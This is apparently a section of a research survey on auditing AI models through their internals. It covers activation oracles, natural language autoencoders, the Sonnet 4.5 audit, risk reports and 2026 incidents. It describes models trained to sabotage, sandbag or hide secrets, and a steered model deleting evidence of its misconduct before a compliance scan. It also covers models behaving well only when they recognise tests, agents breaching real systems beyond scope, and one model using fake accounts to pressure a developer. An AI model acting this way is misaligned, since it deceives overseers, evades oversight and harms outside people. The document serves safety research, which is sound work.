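Auditors do much better when a model hasn't learned to conceal its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones. Five models is a small sample, though. An audit that catches only half of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

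### Activation oracles

An auditor using an SAE can find only what the SAE's features capture and their labels describe. Newer methods instead train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. For example, an activation oracle takes another model's activations and a question, such as "What is this model's goal?", and writes an answer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholders in the question and add one activation at each. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation to explain, the oracle continues from

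h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about instructions the other model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Researchers can get the correct answers for all three from the original text or its existing labels.

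Oracles are best tested on whether they can report information that isn't in the text. For models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed secret instructions, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the best earlier method 52%. The oracles had never trained on activations from models with secrets.

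An oracle gives an answer even when the activation doesn't contain one, and Karvonen and colleagues say that theirs often guess wrong. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confident fabrications when researchers pressed for details. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the nearby text from the activation and infers an answer from it. Anyone who read the same text could do as well, so these successes don't increase coverage.

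Some of the poor results came from how answers were scored. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, one oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

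Bauer and colleagues' own oracles gave less vague answers, but these still often included made-up information. Extra training on specific tasks never made the oracles better than simple linear probes.

An oracle's answer is more reliable when the oracle gives it repeatedly. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases still had an answer. The oracle was therefore right on about 18% of all cases, so an auditor would get far fewer false answers but miss more of the secrets.

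In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the best internal tools, but agents that had them beat agents with chat alone on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

An oracle can also have blind spots. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that failed to name a particular concept, although a simple linear method could still detect it inside them. The oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers. An auditor who trusted such an oracle would wrongly conclude that the concept was absent.

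### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles train on questions with known answers, which limits what researchers can teach them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no such questions. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description z of an activation h. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

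‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. An NLA is therefore like an SAE that uses English instead of a dictionary of latents.

The reconstructor is a copy of the original model that stops at the layer h came from. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, its activation after reading a description isn't the one researchers want, so a further learned step converts it into an estimate of h. The closer this estimate is to h, the higher the verbaliser's reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense.

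Their NLAs for three Claude models leave 20% to 40% of the variance in activations unexplained. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written its rhyme, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two to the model's real activation changed the rhyme about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had identified something the model was using.

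The same description also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt. Such confabulation is common, though the false claims usually relate to the subject. An NLA describing a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Auditors can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions this way.

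As with an SAE, accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a test in an artificial setting where the truth is known. Verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which false statements carried information that the reconstructor had learned to use. For example, "this text mentions a king" might mean that the text is formal.

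Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the NLAs don't rely heavily on codes that depend on exact wording. The test could still miss a code made of false statements, because a paraphrase of the sentence about the king would still mention a king.

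Like a probe, a true description may pick up something the model doesn't use, as Munigety (2026) points out in *From Correlation to Cause*. The rabbit experiment avoids this problem by changing the activation and observing the effect, but researchers would have to run such a test for every claim they wanted to rely on.

### Whether these methods widen coverage

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the hidden-objective game with agents that could not see the target's training data. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that left out the fictional study. Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

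This is some of the best evidence that describing activations in words can widen coverage. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned the fictional study.

The verbaliser may not have read all of this from the activations, because it began as a copy of the target and its parameters already contained what the target had learned from the fictional documents. A correct clue is still as useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence of what the activation represents. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. Agents with the NLA still missed the objective at least 85% of the time, though it produced dozens of odd habits in the model.

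An NLA reads one layer, and the choice of layer affected what the researchers found. Their successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models, so an auditor with only one of these later-layer NLAs would probably have missed the objective.

Compute also limits coverage. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take about five million tokens. Auditors have to choose which activations to examine, and they may miss a mechanism that acts only briefly.

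The verbaliser may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model can't describe, although other methods can detect it. An NLA may express a rare concept that an SAE lacks, but in the repeated game the NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found. Whether the NLA helped agents find the hidden objective depended on which training data they could search. When they could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the fictional study, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data looked mainly in the later stages, and the NLA raised their success rate.

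To show that an NLA widens coverage, researchers also have to rule out easier ways of getting the same information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model could probably do well on most of their standard tests just by reading the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a check for this when testing for attributes such as an essay writer's native language. It gives the text to the original model, Qwen3-8B, and asks for each attribute in 32 ways. If the model readily answers, an auditor could have learned the same thing by asking it, without the NLA.

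### From planted behaviours to ordinary training

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from activations. In 2024, researchers found that simple probes could detect when models with planted backdoors ("sleeper agents") were misbehaving, but the probes may have worked because the extra training left an unusually clear signal. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. An agent could identify the subject much more accurately by comparing activations from before and after the training than by prompting the model.

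Mixing ordinary data into the training that plants the behaviour is one way to test this objection. General chat made up 90% of the training data for two of the three kinds of secret-keeping model that Karvonen and colleagues studied, and the oracle still beat earlier interpretability methods on both. A concentrated training set therefore can't fully explain its success.

Results were weaker for models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Half of these models' training data was ordinary chat. The oracle could typically use the change in activations to help an agent identify the subject, such as risky finance, but not to help it recognise that anything was wrong with the model. There may have been little more to find, because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

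AuditBench tests this more directly by planting the same 14 behaviours in several ways. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest models to audit and 22.2% on the hardest. Detection rates therefore depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their planting methods produces models most like future ones.

A planted behaviour can also be harder to find than one that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt when auditors tried to expose it. Results from the games could therefore overstate or understate how well auditors would detect a hidden goal that came from ordinary training.

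Ordinary training changes far more of a model at once than planting a single behaviour does. An auditor comparing activations from before and after such training would find differences caused by new facts, better coding and a changed tone, along with any caused by a hidden goal. The goal might also be spread across many representations instead of forming one distinct change.

People can only plant behaviours they can describe, so success in these audits doesn't show that auditors would recognise a kind of misbehaviour nobody had thought of. Failures are more informative, because if auditors can't find a behaviour when they know the model has one, they have little reason to trust a search that finds nothing in an ordinary model.

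The agents in AuditBench may also have found oddities that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing habits, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail because it wasn't the planted one. In an audit of an ordinary model, none of the problems are planted, and auditors have no answer key to show how many they missed.

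## Internal evidence about released models and its use in release decisions

Developers have also begun to audit the internals of models they are about to release, without knowing beforehand what problems there are to find. In 2025 Anthropic published what it believed was the first such audit of a leading model, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. The researchers first searched broadly for what had changed in the model during training, then came to focus on whether it behaved well in tests because it could tell that they were tests.

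### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers trained an SAE on activations from the model's middle layer. They then compared each latent's average activity in the final model with its average activity in a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On prompts that tempt a model to misbehave, several of the latents whose activity rose the most were related to things that aren't real. One was active on false statements and made-up terms, another on fiction, and another on machine-generated filler. A fourth was active on writing about AI safety. Over the same period, the model wrote more often that it seemed to be in a test.

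To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were SAE latents, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time and gave it 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity for misconduct.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave. In one scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. The unmodified model refused. With one of the directions suppressed, the model finished its routine work and then deleted the evidence. The unmodified model may therefore have refused partly because it recognised a test, even though it never mentioned one.

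| Test | How often the unmodified model mentioned a test | Harmful actions, unmodified | Highest rate with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8% to 9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly, but not entirely, because it recognised tests. Without steering, its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took the harmful action in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the research scenarios. When Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved under steering, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own.

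The 8% to 9% is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering to have as large an effect as possible without making the text incoherent. It therefore doesn't estimate the rate of misbehavior in real use. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning, although suppressing ten random latents at the same strength produced no harmful actions. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of the directions also represented something about ethics. The 0% may understate how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the invented scenarios closely resembled ones used in training.

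### How little of the model the audit covered

The SAE covered one layer. Its latents' ID numbers run past one million, and Anthropic listed the ten largest increases on each of six sets of prompts. That is at most 60 latents, or less than 0.006% of the dictionary. The low share isn't a failing in itself, because a computer can measure every latent so that people need to read only those that changed most. But the result then depends heavily on how the researchers ranked the latents.

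The comparison ranked latents by their average change per token, which favours latents that are active often. If training creates a latent for concealment that is active at strength 10 on one token in 1,000, its average rises by 0.01. If a latent for document formatting rises from 1.0 to 1.2 on every token, its average rises by 0.2, twenty times as much. The comparison would also miss anything the model had learned before the early version, unless it became more active later.

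Anthropic reported finding no latents related to deception or secrecy in the comparison, but cautioned that this did not rule out strategic deception. The caution is justified, because DeLeeuw and colleagues found that latents labelled "deception" were inactive during most of the lies they studied. Labelling also requires judgement. The latent for fake or suspicious content raises the probability of the word "fraud", so a more suspicious reader might have classed it as related to deception. Anthropic had better evidence for its reading, since suppressing the latent made the model talk less about tests.

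A second method did not depend on the SAE. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score. The researchers exaggerated the differences between two versions of the model:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If the old model gives the word "test" a score of 1 and the new one gives it 3, setting α to 1 raises the score to 5. When amplified this way, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and sooner. It also became blunter with users who had their facts wrong. Amplification makes rare differences easier to see, but only on the prompts that researchers try.

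### Later models and other developers

Anthropic used SAE latents to monitor the training of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of that model's system card, the company selected latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated system regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which one of these latents reached the 99th percentile of its activity. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. One flagged episode involved a latent for strategic manipulation.

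Looking for peaks can catch brief activity that an average would hide. But a percentile cut-off flags a similar share of transcripts whether the model is behaving well or badly, so someone still has to judge the text. The system also monitors only concepts that Anthropic chose and that the SAE has latents for.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mainly published interpretability research and tools rather than comparable audits of their flagship models. OpenAI's search for latents behind emergent misalignment started from models already misbehaving. Google DeepMind's latest large set of interpretability tools is for its open Gemma 3 models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes the company's aim of finding "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

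### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review

Since 2025 Anthropic has also published risk reports, which bring together its evidence on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that month's report.

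Anthropic now defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for instance because it is unethical. Fully understanding it might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet. By this definition, a model can be misaligned even if all its behaviour looks fine.

The argument nevertheless relies heavily on behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to get round oversight without leaving signs, and several later claims depend on this one. It bases the claim on the models' poor results in tests of reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that a model with strong covert capabilities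 might recognise those tests too, though evidence from natural language autoencoders provides some reassurance. The Anthropic report lists among its limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more, than Anthropic believes.

Reading a model's activations during such tests might not settle the matter, because deception probes gave a useful signal for only one of the two underperforming models in the sandbagging game.

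METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

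A model's hidden goals matter much less if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR's agreement therefore rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities and doesn't depend much on what anyone found inside them. That reason gets weaker as models improve. To reach the same conclusion about a much more capable model, developers will need better evidence about its goals or about their safeguards.

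Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR (2026) also used non-public evidence and its own measurements of the model in its March 2026 review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on the risk of Anthropic's models automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the report, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

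### What internal methods contributed to the incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, developers discovered that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests. They learned about these incidents mostly from transcripts rather than from the models' activations.

In July, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark targeted the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. According to Axios, one agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Investigators could tell from this text, without using an SAE, that the agent knew it was breaking the rules. Their difficulty was that there was so much text that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

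Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three intrusions into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Those contained a fourth intrusion, from January, which staff didn't discover until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

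The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another case in August. In 9 of AISI's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

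The Sonnet 4.5 audit would have been a poor guide to this kind of failure. In that audit, the model behaved better when it treated a situation as unreal, because the situations were tests of ethics. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which may have made an attack seem acceptable. High activity in a latent for fake content could therefore accompany good behaviour in one setting and a real intrusion in the other, and an auditor who had labelled the latent correctly still couldn't predict which from its activity.

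### When models recognise tests

Behavioural evidence is becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, is the nearest thing to an official assessment. Over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries, provided guidance for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

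Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release and couldn't rule out that the low rates of deception it measured were partly due to the model recognising the tests (Fortune, 2025).

Discarding the runs in which a model says it is in a test works only if the model says so every time it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. It recognises 95% of tests and says so in 80% of all tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of all runs. If they discard the 80%, the rate in the remaining runs rises to 2.5%. This is a quarter of the true figure, because the model silently recognised the test in three quarters of those runs.

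Researchers can use steering to investigate silent recognition, which is a strong argument for using internal methods even when they explain little of the model. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers needed only a few directions that influenced the model's recognition of tests, not a full account of how it recognises them. But if they missed other directions that mattered, the model may still have recognised some tests, and the true effect could be larger than they measured.

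After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard". He thought keeping up would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

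### Using partial evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the overall claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Incomplete internal evidence can support or cast doubt on one of these smaller claims. The steering results for Sonnet 4.5 cast doubt on one by giving Anthropic a reason not to take a 0% rate of harmful actions at face value. A developer could use the worst steered result as a more cautious figure.

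An audit that finds nothing is harder to use in a release decision than one that finds a problem. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic divides each kind of risk into the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Finding nothing lowers the first factor but may also raise the third, because misalignment that escapes an audit may escape other safeguards.

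Suppose 20 in 1,000 models have hidden misalignment. An audit finds it in the ten models where it is easy to detect, and monitoring would have prevented all the harm from those models anyway. The audit misses it in the other ten, where it is hard to detect and monitoring prevents only 60% of the harm. Across all 20, monitoring would prevent an average of 80% of the harm.

If the developer scraps the ten models it catches, about 1% of the remaining 990 are misaligned. The ten misaligned models that remain are all hard to detect, and 40% of their harm gets through, so the harm per model is 0.4% of the full harm, the same as before the audit. Multiplying the 1% by the average 20% of harm that gets through would wrongly give 0.2%. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from unknown, widespread misalignment. He argues that if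 Anthropic had not detected such misalignment, it probably would not have prevented the harm either.

### Precise statements of coverage

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. One precaution is to claim no more than the search can support. Researchers could report which layers, latents and inputs they examined, how much of the activations their method failed to reproduce, and its success rate on planted behaviours. Such a report would be more defensible than the claim that "no deception circuit exists".

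For the Sonnet 4.5 comparison, such a statement might say that researchers used one SAE at one layer to compare two versions of the model on particular sets of prompts, and that they interpreted none of the latents whose average activity rose most as representing deception or secrecy. A reader could then see that the search did not cover other layers, the reconstruction error or latents that are rarely active.

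When Anthropic described its search for intrusions, it gave the number of transcripts searched, the signs that the first stage looked for, and the number of transcripts that Claude reviewed. Readers can infer from this that the first stage might miss an intrusion that left no web address, IP address or similar sign in the transcript.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an interpretability claim has to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before people can use it to evaluate a model. Its hypothetical example is a translation model trained on text in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words. The neuron may represent "doctor", which would make the model biased, or "male", which would not. No example from the training text can show which it represents.

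A coverage statement should describe how researchers tried to disprove their own labels, and on what kinds of text. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. If an audit uses only one of these formats, a developer should not assume the result applies to the other.

### A register of what the decision-maker doesn't understand

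Even a well-written coverage statement is little use if the person approving the release doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that safety cases are losing their connection with human understanding. Developers are under pressure to move quickly, and AI systems can now produce documents that look coherent without anyone having understood the subject.

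One proposal is that the decision-maker write a personal statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why that is the right way to frame the decision. For each of these, the decision-maker must show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The statement includes a "residual-incomprehension register", which lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters.

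Someone could record in the register that nobody has examined the SAE's reconstruction error. The decision-maker might reasonably accept this gap for a model that summarises public documents, but it could be a reason to refuse a model that will write code for the company's own safety research. The register requires somebody to decide this for each use, instead of recording "interpretability audit: passed" for all of them.

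Barrett and colleagues also ask for a list of simplifications, with a judgement on whether each is true enough for the decision. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation is an obvious candidate for this list. It may be accurate enough to suggest which transcripts to read but not to show that a model has no hidden goal.

They tried the method on a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and based part of the safety argument on a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming. They found that the method was usable and led them to change both the design and the argument. They had not yet tested whether the personal statements reveal how well a real decision-maker understands a system. A register also lists only the gaps that somebody has noticed. Companies that buy access to a model face another problem, because developers don't currently give customers a safety case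 for the model to build into their own.

### Whether internal evidence would convince anyone

Even if an audit finds signs of misalignment in a model's internals, that evidence alone is unlikely to convince many people, according to *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. For example, a deception probe might give a higher score when researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape. Redwood doubts that this would persuade a company to withdraw a valuable model, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support. People would want to see the model do something recognisably bad.

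Internal evidence could still lead researchers to that behaviour. A suspicious latent might suggest a type of prompt to try, and the resulting transcript could persuade people who don't know what latents are. Redwood Research warns against searching too hard, since researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned by trying enough ways to elicit bad behaviour.

The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 are a borderline case. Anyone can understand what it means for a model to delete incriminating files, but a sceptic can object that the researchers caused the deletion by altering the model. The results with random latents weaken this objection, but a prompt that made the unaltered model delete the files would be much more convincing.

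Some uses don't require convincing a wide audience. Staff who believe the evidence could limit the model's access. Researchers could use the detector to compare ways of removing misalignment. A company could also commit by contract to take a particular step if a named detector gave a certain result. Redwood Research compares such a contract to a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. Agreeing on the detector beforehand would avoid an argument about interpretability when withdrawing the model would cost the most.

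People can't reasonably insist on behavioural evidence if models recognise tests and behave well in them, but that doesn't make internal evidence any more persuasive. Redwood Research accepts that its argument has an uncomfortable implication. If a model's harmful actions become too subtle for people to understand even with help, the model could carry them out without leaving evidence that would persuade anyone to act. Internal evidence would be more likely to persuade people if researchers could read a model's malign reasoning and use it to predict what the model did next.

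### Selective publication and the missing answer

Nearly all the published internal evidence about flagship models comes from Anthropic, which decides what to publish. A separate METR assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows how much can be missing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened and describe which conclusions they affected.

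Developers may have good reasons for secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a published example is typical. Outsiders can't tell how many searches produced nothing or how often a latent gave a false alarm. A developer that publishes no internal findings may have found nothing, found something worrying or never looked.

Even full disclosure wouldn't reveal how often Sonnet 4.5 would delete incriminating files if it were convinced that the situation was real. Nobody knows that rate, so nobody can check whether the highest steered rate of 8% to 9% overestimates or underestimates it. Developers sometimes learn something from incidents about what their methods missed.
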